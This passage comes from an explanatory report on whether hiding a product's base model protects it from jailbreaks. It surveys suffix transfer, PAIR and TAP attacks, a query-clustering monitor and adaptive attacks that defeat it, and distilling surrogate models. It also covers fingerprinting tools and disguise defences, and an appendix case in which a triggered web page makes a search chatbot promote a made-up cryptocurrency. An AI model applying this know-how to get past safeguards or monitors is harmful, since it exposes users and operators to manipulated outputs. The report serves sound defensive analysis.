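The transfer within the Qwen family contrasts with the earlier finding that suffixes made partly on one Llama 2 model almost never worked on derivatives of a larger Llama 2 model. However, the attacks had different aims, and Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only on tasks where the attack had worked at least sometimes on the source model. Knowing the model family is probably enough for an attacker with some families but not others.

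Attackers can make suffixes less dependent on a single model. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on suffixes from three model families (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1) and reports that the generated suffixes also work on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Both targets are old, and no similar result has appeared for the best-defended models of 2026. Transfer also depends on the source model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes from a Llama 3.2 model with stronger safety training transferred better to a weaker Qwen model than the other way round. An attacker who doesn't know the target might therefore do best to develop suffixes on a model with strong safety training.

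### Learning from the target's replies

A query-adaptive attack does not need to transfer from another model because the attacker refines it on the target itself. The standard early example is PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. After each failure, the attacking model receives its prompt, the target's reply and a judge's score, then tries again. With the usual settings, PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most 3 rounds each, so it sends at most 90 queries.

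PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4, taking an average of 24 queries when it succeeded. On Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training, it succeeded on 88% after an average of 10 queries. GCG needed around 256,000 evaluations per request on Vicuna and succeeded on 56%. An attacker can run those evaluations on a private copy, but only after finding out which model to copy. However, PAIR never succeeded on Claude 2.

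TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (2023), turns each conversation into a branching search. The attacking model writes several variations of a prompt, drops the off-topic ones and sends the rest to the target. It keeps the most promising few and varies them again. With three rounds, three variations per prompt and at most four prompts kept per round, a search from one starting point sends the target at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 queries.

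These methods still work on recent models, though much less often. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful. The table gives success rates in per cent.

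| Attack | Uses the target's replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play scripts | No | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| PAIR | Yes | 7.66 | 4.70 (partial run) | Not run |
| TAP | Yes | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |

Feedback helped most on Fable 5, where persuasion without feedback hardly ever worked. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message did nearly as well as a tree search. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, so part of the difference between the two Fable models may come from the attacker.

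The success of these attacks can depend heavily on the attacking model. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 as the attacker in one version of TAP, success on Qwen3-4B rose from 10.7% to 45.2%. TAP with GPT-5 could only send queries to the target, yet it did better than GCG, which had full access to the target's weights and reached 24.1%. When GPT-5 was the target, TAP's success rate was below 5% per attempt.

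Many attackers simply continue the conversation over several turns. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested this on 15 closed models from five companies. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports success rates of 2 to 65% for single prompts and 8 to 88% for attacks over several turns. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single prompts to 24.7% in conversations, and against Gemini 3 Pro it rose from 18.1% to 73.4%. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations. Cisco chose some of the prompts because they were known to work well, and it tested the models without the prompts and filters that a finished product would add, so these are not the rates to expect from a typical product.

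In one of Cisco's comparisons, 88% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, and 43% succeeded with it switched on. An attacker who knew that a product used Grok 4.1 Fast would still have to test it to learn which success rate to expect.

### Limiting the queries

A product's maker can interfere with a query-adaptive attack because each step passes through the product. The obvious way is to limit how many messages a user may send. This stops long searches, but an ordinary customer might send 24 messages in an afternoon. Franco also found that about half of TAP's successes on the two Fable models came in the first round, and a limit low enough to prevent those would make most chatbots unusable.

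Monitoring can do more because failed attempts tend to be similar. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who learns only whether a safety filter has blocked each query. With up to 9,600 queries per request, a version of PAIR got past an ordinary filter for 80% of requests. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a newer method with a budget of 250,000 queries, succeeded for 77%.

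The researchers then added a monitor that groups queries with similar meanings. Once a group has five queries, a language model checks a sample of them together. If they look like an attack, the system blocks all later queries in that group. PAIR's success rate fell to 9% and the other method's to zero. The monitor has to cover traffic from all users, because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. It may also block innocent users who ask about similar things.

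The monitor isn't a complete solution either. When the researchers adapted the attacks to it, success rates rose again, to as much as 100%. The experiment counted an attack as successful whenever the filter let a harmful request through, without checking what a model would have answered. Even so, the filter and the monitor made a large difference to attackers who never used the name of the model they protected.

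### Making a stand-in from harmless answers

An attacker who cannot identify the base model can try to build a similar one. Angell and colleagues found that their similarity measure predicted how well jailbreaks transfer between models. They also tested whether an attacker could deliberately increase that similarity through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. The attacker can then develop jailbreaks on the trained model, called a surrogate, without the target's maker noticing.

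They trained three surrogate models, each to imitate a target from a different model family. Qwen2.5 7B imitated Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B imitated Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B. For each pair, they sent the target 52,000 ordinary instructions and trained the surrogate on the answers in a single pass.

They never sent the target a harmful request during this stage. They mixed in 5,120 refusals that the surrogate had written before the training, so that it would keep its safety training.

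Similarity between the Gemma and Qwen models rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These are large increases, since few of the 380 pairs in the earlier comparison scored above 0.5. Most of the increase came early in training, which suggests an attacker could use fewer than 52,000 answers.

To see whether jailbreaks transferred better as well, the researchers took the set A of prompts whose average score on the surrogate was at least some threshold τ. They then calculated

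mean transfer score = (1/|A|) × Σ (best of ten scores on the target),

where the sum runs over the prompts in A and each score lies between 0 and 1. They tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. The transfer score rose during distillation for all three pairs at every threshold.

They also ran GCG on each surrogate before and after distillation, and the suffixes from the distilled version always transferred better. For the two Qwen surrogates, though, the attacks were still unreliable after distillation, scoring about a quarter or lower on the target.

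An attacker can use distillation without knowing the target's base model. The attacker picks any convenient open-weight model, collects the target's answers and trains the chosen model on them. Distillation hardly changed the similarity between the two models when they already belonged to the same family. It therefore helps most when the attacker has started from the wrong family, which is the mistake that hiding the base model is meant to cause.

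The experiment was easier than an attack on a real product would be. The targets were open models that answered general questions freely, whereas a shop's assistant might decline anything unrelated to the shop. Tens of thousands of questions from one account would also stand out, even if a filter flagged none of them. A limit on queries might work better against this attack than against PAIR, because the attacker needs far more queries.

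### Where the name still matters

Hiding the base model can hinder attackers who prepare in advance and get no useful feedback from the product. The clearest example is an attack that uses a GCG suffix dependent on the weights of one open model. Concealment can also hinder the readable prompts that Tan and colleagues optimised on a base model, though many of these worked even when optimised on the wrong one. A prompt chosen because it works on one model snapshot may also be useless on a product that runs another.

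Hiding the base model probably protects a company's internal email assistant more than it protects a public chatbot. Anyone who opens an account with most public chatbots can try an attack and see the response. An outsider can send an internal assistant a message with hidden instructions but may never see how it responds, and each failed message risks discovery. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, an attacker who knows which one can test messages on their own copy first.

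Even this attacker can instead prepare a readable prompt on another model. In Chao and colleagues' tests on Gemini, PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4 succeeded 44% of the time, while GCG suffixes made on Vicuna succeeded 4% of the time. Those models are old and the two sets of prompts came from different sources, but the gap fits the other evidence that readable prompts depend less on the model.

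Attacks that need a model's weights are also improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented new search algorithms that reached success rates of up to 80% against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety model, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. A product that uses an open-weight filter may therefore have reason to hide which filter it uses, as well as its base model.

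## How outsiders identify a hidden model

Hiding a base model's name only hinders attackers who can't find it out some other way. Many can, because models answer the same question in recognisably different ways, and fingerprinting tools use these differences to identify a product's model. The name can also become known without any testing, as it did with Cursor's Composer 2.

### Asking the model its name

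The simplest approach is to ask the product which model it runs on. Pasquini and colleagues tried this on the 42 models in *LLMmap* and found the answers unreliable. Only a few models, mostly open-weight ones, could name themselves or their developer. Even these usually gave just the family, such as Llama or Phi, and only one gave its exact version. A product's maker can also put a false name in the system prompt for the model to repeat.

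Many models gave the name of a competitor's model when asked what they were. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and a model called SOLAR answered that it was GPT-3. This usually happens because developers train models on text generated by other companies' models, typically OpenAI's.

A wrong answer can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Microsoft's larger Phi-3-medium models correctly answered "Phi", so this question distinguishes them from Phi-3-mini. Questions about a model's training data work similarly, because models often make up the answer and different models make up different ones.

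### Eight questions and a set of signatures

To identify the model behind a product, LLMmap sends the product a few questions and compares the answers with those of known models. It takes its name and general approach from Nmap, a program that identifies a computer's operating system by sending it unusual network messages and examining the replies.

A good question for this purpose has to meet two criteria. Let d be a measure of how much two answers differ, and E an average. The answers should differ as much as possible between any two model versions v and v′, so the question q should make this quantity large:

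E[d(LLM_v(q), LLM_v′(q))]

The answers of any one version should also stay much the same when the system prompt, sampling settings or other parts of the prompting configuration change from s to s′. The question should therefore make this quantity small:

E[d(s(LLM_v(q)), s′(LLM_v(q)))]

Asking a model to do a simple sum would not help identify it, because nearly every model gives the same answer. Asking for the model's name is often unreliable because the same model can answer differently under different system prompts.

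Requests that models refuse work well for identifying a hidden model because models word their refusals differently, and a system prompt rarely changes whether a model refuses. Pasquini and colleagues also used questions about the model itself, questions with an uncontroversial moral or factual answer, and oddly formed inputs such as a greeting in several languages. They put some of the questions inside text that tells the model to ignore its other instructions, which made the answers depend less on the system prompt.

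The researchers started with about 50 questions and chose eight with a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the question that most improves accuracy. Some questions that revealed little alone were useful in combination.

LLMmap first uses an existing language model to turn each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then combines the eight question-and-answer pairs. In one version of LLMmap, the network picks one of the 42 models it covers. In the other, it produces a signature of 384 numbers, and the tool looks for the most similar signature in a database. The researchers trained the signature-producing network to give similar signatures to answers from the same model, even under different system prompts, and dissimilar ones to answers from different models.

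They trained and tested both versions on simulated products. For training, they ran each model under 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and, in some cases, retrieval or instructions to reason step by step. The test products used system prompts and settings that had not appeared in training.

The first version identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions. It reached about 90% with three questions, and its accuracy levelled off after eight. The version with signatures was right 91% of the time.

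New models come out constantly, so the researchers also tested how well the tool identifies models that its network wasn't trained on. They left each model out of the training in turn and added only its signature to the database. The tool identified the omitted models with 81.2% accuracy. An attacker can therefore keep the tool up to date by querying each new model once it is available to download or rent, without retraining the network.

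Some of the errors would hardly matter to an attacker. The first version of the tool was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with similar ones such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. Tan and colleagues found that attacks can transfer between models derived from the same base model, so attacks prepared on Smaug by mistake might still work on Llama 3 70B.

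### Longer system prompts and newer models

LLMmap's questions are unusual enough for a product's filters to flag. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) ran the eight questions through common filters. A jailbreak detector flagged four of them. A filter for off-topic messages, set up for each of 18 assistants, flagged 133 of the 144 question-assistant pairs.

AdaptPrint avoids this by asking questions that suit the product. A language model writes a question on the product's subject, such as databases or event planning. It should be specific enough that one model answers it in much the same way each time, but not so simple that all models give the same answer. The tool then compares the product with the candidate models in three ways:

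- It asks each candidate the same question.
- It gives each candidate the beginning of the product's answer and asks it to continue.
- It asks the product a follow-up question, then gives each candidate the whole conversation so far and the same follow-up.

The second and third comparisons reduce the influence of the hidden system prompt because the candidates receive text that the product has already written under that prompt. In a preliminary test on four models, each model generally assigned a higher probability to its own earlier answers than the other models did. A candidate that is the same model as the product should therefore tend to continue the answer similarly. The tool scores similarity in meaning and wording, and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

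Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates to choose from. It ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and in the top three in 90.3%. This took three starting questions, for a total of six messages, and cost about four cents per product. With one starting question, it ranked the right model first 56 to 66% of the time.

LLMmap's accuracy was only 36.6% when the same team ran it on their test. Many of the system prompts were several times longer than those the team took from LLMmap's original evaluation, and most of the candidate models were newer. Accuracy rose to 57.4% when the stored signatures came from a variety of system prompts and there were only 12 candidates, which suggests that the system prompt was a large part of the reason for the low accuracy. The 95.3% in the original evaluation is probably too high an estimate for a current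 product with detailed instructions.

The researchers also tried AdaptPrint on a public chatbot for Python programmers whose page lists its model as GPT-4o mini. The tool correctly identified the model with two messages, but this was a single case. The method also assumes that one model answers every message, so a product that sends different questions to different models would be harder to identify.

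### An attack that begins with identification

In an appendix to *LLMmap*, Pasquini and colleagues show how an attacker could identify a hidden model. They ran a local copy of HuggingChat, an open-source chat interface that can search the web, on the open-weight model Phi-3-mini with a randomly chosen system prompt. Acting as an attacker who didn't know the model, they sent LLMmap's eight questions through the web interface, and LLMmap ranked the correct model version first.

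The attacker then downloaded Phi-3-mini and used its gradients to optimise a trigger, a string of mostly meaningless text that makes the model follow whatever instruction accompanies it. The attacker put the trigger in a simulated web page with an instruction to promote a made-up cryptocurrency. When a user's search led the chatbot to the page, the chatbot recommended the currency. The attacker contacted the chatbot only to identify its model and to carry out the attack.

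The appendix describes one successful run and gives no success rate. It also reports no test of a trigger made for a different model, so it can't show how much identifying the model contributed to the success. The best evidence on this is the experiment by Hofer and colleagues, in which strings optimised on a small Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5. If triggers like the one in the appendix are equally specific to one model, an attacker needs to identify the model before using them.

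### Naming the parent of a fine-tuned model

Many products run on a derivative of a base model, and the attacker has never seen that derivative's answers. The attacker then needs to identify the base model it was made from, which is harder because fine-tuning changes the answers that a fingerprinting tool compares.

Pasquini and colleagues looked at this briefly, using five derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how far each derivative's signature had moved from the original's. A version with its refusals removed moved least, because it still answered most questions as before. A version trained on medical data moved furthest, and it now named OpenAI as its developer and worded its refusals differently. The researchers expect a heavily retrained model to look like an entirely new one. They reported only distances, not whether LLMmap would have identified the right parent.

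*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested five tools on 22 open-weight derivatives with documented parents. Each tool ranked about 19 candidate parents for every derivative. The tools were LLMmap, the paper's own BReF and three other published tools. ZeroPrint slightly rewords its prompts and measures how the answers change. Model Equality Testing statistically compares large samples of text from two models. REEF compares the models' internal activations.

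| Tool | What it needs from each model | Parent ranked first (of 22) | Parent in top three (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 8 answers | 5 | 11 |
| ZeroPrint | 200 answers | 7 | 9 |
| Model Equality Testing | 250 short texts | 14 | 15 |
| REEF | Internal activations for 200 statements | 15 | 21 |
| BReF | Answer probabilities for 13,594 inputs | 22 | 22 |

Across the 22 cases, random guessing would rank the parent model first about once and in the top three between three and four times. LLMmap did better, but an attacker who relied on its first choice would have prepared for the wrong model in 17 cases.

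The test was harder for LLMmap than a typical product would be. In 13 of the 22 cases, the derivative came from instruction tuning or chat training, so its parent was generally a raw model, trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. Such a model hasn't learned the refusals and self-descriptions that LLMmap looks for. A product maker would more often start from a finished chat model. But the test was easier in that the models had no elaborate system prompts to alter their answers.

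BReF gives some idea of how much evidence of a model's parentage survives fine-tuning. It uses 971 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and makes 13 small edits to every question, such as adding a space or changing the punctuation around the options. For every option it calculates

r = log(p_edited) − log(p_original)

where p is the probability that the model gives to that option. This produces 13 × 4 = 52 numbers per question, which describe how the edits shift the model's preferences. For each pair of models, BReF selects the 25 questions on which both react most strongly, then checks whether their preferences shift in the same direction.

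The perfect score depends somewhat on these settings. BReF ranked the parent first in 20 cases when it used 30 questions instead of 25, and in 19 cases when it used 100. Rearranging the answer options lowered the score to between 18 and 20. These results are still far better than LLMmap's, but most outsiders couldn't obtain them because BReF needs the probabilities of all four options, and a chat window returns only text.

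Model Equality Testing needs only text and gave 14 correct answers out of 22, but an attacker would probably do worse with it on finished products. It compares everything about the way two models write, and a system prompt can change much of that. When Li and colleagues also tested it on unmodified models with varied system prompts, it was right just 7.5% of the time.

AdaptPrint's own test on derivatives comes closest to a real product. Li and colleagues tested it on two derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B, one for reasoning, code and mathematics and one for medicine, each with a suitable system prompt. Across six sampling settings per model, AdaptPrint ranked the parent first in 8 of 12 attempts and in the top five in 11. That is encouraging for an attacker, but it is very little evidence, because there were only two models and both had been trained lightly, with LoRA.

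### One-word answers

Another approach looks at a model's habits in trivial choices rather than at its longer writing. Language models asked for a random number don't choose evenly. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) collected answers from 165 models to ten requests of this kind, such as for a number, a colour or a city, in four languages. The models were on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, one Qwen model gave 42 all 30 times, while a Claude model favoured 47.

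Each combination of request and language gives a distribution of answers. Bruckner compares two models A and B by averaging over all n combinations:

D(A, B) = (1/n) × [JSD₁ + … + JSDₙ]

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two distributions of answers is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The JSD was typically 0.140 between two sets of answers from the same model and 0.463 between sets from different models.

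The model most similar to a given one belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. The method is better at checking a specific guess. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it wrongly rejected 7.3% of true matches and wrongly accepted 7.3% of false ones. An attacker who compared a product with all 165 models at that threshold could expect about 12 false matches, so it would make more sense to get a short list from another tool first.

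Bruckner also found what may be a hidden base model. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, had a distance of 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, about the same as the distance between two samples from a single model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical result, not an accusation, and notes that such measurements can have innocent explanations.

Extensive further training can hide a model's origin from this method. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models, a documented derivative of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, so an attacker who trusted the result would have downloaded a model from the wrong family. But Cogito v2.1, whose developer started from DeepSeek V3, was still closest to three DeepSeek models.

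Bruckner could write the system prompt and switch off the models' reasoning, which users of a finished product normally can't do, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work through a product's chat window.

### How much identification is worth to an attacker

Hiding the model lowers an attack's success rate, on average, by the chance that the attacker picks the wrong model multiplied by the difference in success rate between attacks developed on the right model and attacks developed on a wrong one. That difference was at most about 38 percentage points in the newer experiments by Tan and colleagues.

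Concealment lowers attack success by at most about 7 points if the attacker identifies the base model 80.6% of the time, as AdaptPrint did with unmodified models. The limit rises to about 29 points if the attacker is right in only 5 of 22 cases, as LLMmap was with derivatives. These estimates are rough because they combine studies of different models, but they suggest that concealment protects a heavily adapted model better than one that a company has only put behind a system prompt.

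An attacker can prepare a separate attack for each of several likely parent models. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, even LLMmap ranked the parent among its top three choices half the time. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) develops the idea of naming several candidates into a method that returns a small set designed to include every true parent with high probability.

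Attackers can also test whether a hidden model is related to a particular open-weight model, using the method in *Stemma* (2026). It needs the open-weight model's output probabilities, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can compute, but only ordinary text from the hidden model. *Stemma* was developed for auditing and assumes that nobody has altered the product to evade the test.

### Identifying the model behind an agent

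Fingerprinting tools of this kind need a product that answers an outsider's questions. A company's internal email assistant might not answer them, and hiding the model's name seemed most useful for that sort of product. But an assistant that acts as an agent also visits websites and uses other people's services, and its behaviour there can reveal its model.

In *Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), the defender identifies the attacker's model. To find out which models criminals use to run automated cyberattacks, the researchers built decoy services containing something an attacking agent would want, such as login credentials. To get it, the agent must name its model while connecting and then write short texts, such as a justification for a change to the system.

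The defender sees only what the agent sends to the decoy. The researchers' software takes the first plausible model name it receives. If it receives none, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models by how often sequences of two to five characters appear. On two of the decoy services, this identified the correct model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of runs.

These agents gave their model's real name far more often than the results for older chatbots would suggest. They gave the real name in 89% of runs and a false one in 32%, sometimes both in the same run. Many of the false names belonged to retired models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the software ignores a list of names that agents often give falsely. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names no longer helped to identify the model, but the agents' writing still did.

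Outsiders can also identify the harness, the software that runs the agent's commands and passes the results back to the model. Harnesses differ, for example, in how long they let a slow command run and how they mask passwords before the model sees them. Tests of such details identified the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs.

The experiments covered only attacking agents, but a company's own agent could leave similar traces on a website that an attacker controls. In a study the paper cites, Lugoloobi and colleagues gave browsing agents harmless tasks and identified which of 14 candidate models was behind an agent from the actions and timings that a website recorded. An attacker might therefore be able to identify the model behind an internal assistant by getting it to open a link, without seeing a reply. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it.

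### When the name gets out by itself

Many sources besides the product itself can reveal its base model. Model-sharing platforms let developers state on a model's page which model they started from. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that this disclosure is optional and that no mechanism exists to verify it, so it gives an attacker a good lead but not proof. Carelessly handled files can also reveal the model. *Say Shibboleth* recounts a case in which an attacker accidentally exposed logs and configuration files, from which Unit 42 learned that the attacker was using a DeepSeek model.

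Cursor's Composer 2 is the best-documented case involving a commercial product. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributed the model's improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run", which had provided "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining requires an existing model, so an attentive reader could infer that Cursor had started from one. The post didn't name that model. By early April it mentioned the technical report, which identifies the model as Kimi K2.5, but the post still didn't name it.

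The model's name was public by 20 March 2026. That day, Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor on the launch and said it was proud that its model provided the foundation. In the same statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the same day that Composer 2 had started from an open model. According to Dataconomy, he said Cursor was complying with the licence and would train a model entirely by itself in future.

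Accounts differ on who found out first. VentureBeat credited the developer who intercepted Cursor's traffic, and cozypet's *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* credits a developer who looked at the programming interface. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) is consistent with these accounts, as it mentions users who had noticed references to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead says that Kimi employees investigated the model themselves. Willison describes Moonshot's statement as a response to existing reports, so the developer's discovery probably came first, though Moonshot's staff may well have made their own checks.

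Kimi K2.5's licence might have required Cursor to disclose the model's name even if nobody had looked for it. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the licence requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The clause that cozypet quotes requires such companies to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in the product's interface. Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2". The Decoder says the commercial licence ran through Fireworks, so whether the clause applied to Cursor depends on the arrangement between the two companies. Without such an arrangement, a product above either threshold could not hide this base model and still comply with its licence.

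Cursor could block the interception of its traffic, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from confirming the model's name, and Moonshot had an obvious interest in publicising a well-known customer.

In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports also started from Kimi K2.5. An attacker who had downloaded Kimi K2.5 in March to prepare attacks on Composer 2 would still have had the right base model for Composer 2.5.

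## Whether a product can disguise its model

Besides withholding the name of its base model, a company can change the product's output so that a fingerprinting tool picks the wrong model. This also affects ordinary customers, because their questions can look like an attacker's.

### Blocking the most revealing answers

Pasquini and colleagues tried to defeat their own tool, LLMmap, which identified the right model about 95% of the time when the model was undisguised. They assumed that the product's maker knows what kinds of question the tool sends. An attacker could get round a list of banned questions by rewording them, so the defence checked the product's replies instead. It flagged any reply that mentioned the model's name or developer, or contained a typical refusal phrase such as "I cannot provide".

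The researchers tested two ways of handling a flagged reply. One replaced it with a fixed short refusal. The other sent the question to a random model from the 42 that LLMmap covers and returned that model's answer. Each cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random model's answers worked better because they pointed LLMmap to the wrong model, whereas the refusal only removed evidence.

Both methods could have side effects. With the fixed refusal, a shop's assistant that runs on a Google model could no longer mention the Google phones the shop sells. Borrowing answers could be dangerous, because the defence would send another model the requests that the product's own model had refused, and that model might comply. A maker could choose only models with strong safety training, but would still have to run or rent several models to hide one.

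An attacker can also avoid the questions the defence covers. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests and the questions about the model's identity with other kinds, LLMmap became about as accurate as before. To block those too, a product might have to stop answering simple factual questions.

Attackers can automate the search for new questions. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, used reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses questions from a pool of 50. It adds them one at a time and is rewarded for identifying models accurately with few questions. With three questions, it identified the correct model among nine small open-weight models in 169 of 180 attempts (93.9%), compared with 148 (82.2%) for three questions picked at random from the same pool. The test was easier than LLMmap's own because it varied only the sampling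 settings, not the system prompt. Still, the accuracy of random questions suggests that an attacker has many usable sets to choose from.

### Ordinary questions reveal the model too

A fingerprinting tool can identify a model using ordinary questions. Pasquini and colleagues drew three random sets of 30 from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions, such as summarising a paragraph or finding a synonym. Each was less informative than one of LLMmap's special questions, but with enough of them the tool's accuracy reached about 90%.

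An attacker could draw a new set of questions for every product and retrain the tool on it, and the product could not distinguish these questions from a customer's. AdaptPrint, Li and colleagues' tool, already uses harmless questions about the product's subject.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, show that recognising only the known questions helps little. They trained a small classifier to spot LLMmap's questions and send them to a second model, which the product was disguised as. LLMmap then named the second model 35 to 70% of the time. A different tool that used ordinary chat questions gave exactly the same results with this defence as without it.

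With newer models, a single ordinary reply can be enough to identify the model. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 799 open-ended prompts from eight models of different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. A simple classifier identified the source of a reply 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B only 66.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an attacker may learn a model's family more easily than its exact version.

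Operating systems, which the original Nmap identifies, have less of this problem. Their makers could agree on incidental details, such as the order of certain fields in a network message, without making the systems work any worse. But a language model's replies are the service itself, so Pasquini and colleagues doubt that any practical defence could fully hide a model's behaviour while keeping the model useful.

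### Rewriting every reply

If any question can reveal the model, the product has to disguise every reply. Kurian and colleagues tested such a disguise by having a second model reword the first model's answers, with instructions to keep the meaning but remove anything that might identify the source. They chose the second model at random from the other eight models in their test.

Rewriting reduced LLMmap's accuracy in identifying these models from 90–100% to 5–45%, depending on the model. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Averaged over all nine models, it was 24.4% with the best of seven sets of instructions and 47.4% with the worst.

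To check whether the meaning survived, the researchers turned the original and the rewritten reply into lists of numbers, a and b, and calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Texts with very similar meanings score close to 1. The rewritten replies averaged 0.956 with the best instructions, so they stayed close to the originals. But a reply with one wrong figure or a missing "not" can also score highly, and the researchers did not measure whether the answers were still correct. They acknowledge that rewriting often loses the exact wording. This could break a computer program or distort a quotation from a contract, though it may not matter in a conversation about holidays.

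The method also adds a second model's work to each reply, and the second model can't start until the first has finished. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) consider someone who hosts a stolen model and wants to hide its origin. They point out that rephrasing its replies well takes another model of the same quality, and a host who had one wouldn't need the stolen model. Similarly, a product's maker who uses a weak rewriting model risks spoiling the replies, and could have used a strong one to write them in the first place.

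Kurian and colleagues recognise that an attacker may overcome the disguise by repeating the test. At 24.4% accuracy, LLMmap would give the right name about five times in 20 tests. It named the rewriting model 17.2% of the time, but those answers were spread over eight possible rewriters, or about 2% each. The right name would therefore come up most often, unless the other wrong answers favoured one name. Repeating the test wouldn't work for the best-hidden models, which LLMmap identified only 5% of the time.

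The attacker can also train a tool on rewritten text, which Kurian and colleagues did not try. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers on replies that another model had paraphrased. They were about 91% accurate, close to the accuracy on the original replies. One-paragraph summaries were harder to identify, but few customers would accept summaries in place of full answers.

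How well rewriting disguises a model depends heavily on the kind of rewriting. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies identified which of seven models had written a passage 98.7% of the time. Translating the passages into another language and back lowered this only to 96.7%. Paraphrasing lowered it to 53.1%, and imitating a different style lowered it to 29.0%, about twice the rate for guessing. A company that already wants its product to write in a house style might therefore partly disguise the model with little extra work.

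Modarres and colleagues found a smaller effect. Full paraphrasing lowered their classifier's accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9%. When they also removed opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation, the classifier still identified the model behind 55.9% of replies. No company could send its customers text like that, and an attacker would normally have more than one reply to work with.

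By the earlier estimate, concealment could lower attack success by at most about 38 percentage points, and the limit is lower if the attacker can sometimes identify the model despite rewriting. If the attacker identifies it 24.4% of the time, as LLMmap did after rewriting, concealment could lower attack success by up to 29 points. If the attacker's tool is right 71.9% of the time, the limit is about 11 points. These figures are rough because they combine very different studies, but they show that the benefit depends heavily on whether the attacker has prepared for rewritten text.

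Someone who can observe a product's encrypted network traffic can learn about its model without reading the text. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports identifying models from such traffic with 93.2% accuracy, or 69.5% when the prompts were reworded. Adding dummy data or sending replies in batches would obscure the traffic patterns, but would use more bandwidth or slow the product down.

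### Training one model to imitate another

A company could train its model to write like a different one instead of rewriting the model's replies. Zhang and colleagues studied this as a kind of fraud, in which a provider advertises a strong model but secretly serves a cheaper one. A company could also use their method, GhostPrint, to hide its base model.

GhostPrint collects the strong model's replies to the sort of questions a fingerprinting tool asks, then trains the cheap model to reproduce them, using LoRA to limit the cost of training. In an optional further step, the cheap model writes several replies to each question, a copy of the fingerprinting tool selects the most convincing, and the cheap model trains on those too.

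The researchers assumed that the provider knows how LLMmap works and what kinds of question it asks, but not the exact questions. The table shows the percentage of times the tool named the imitated model. The last column gives the tool's result on the real one.

| Cheap model and the model it imitates | Before training | After training | Real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as Gemma 1.1 7B | 12 | 95 | 92 |
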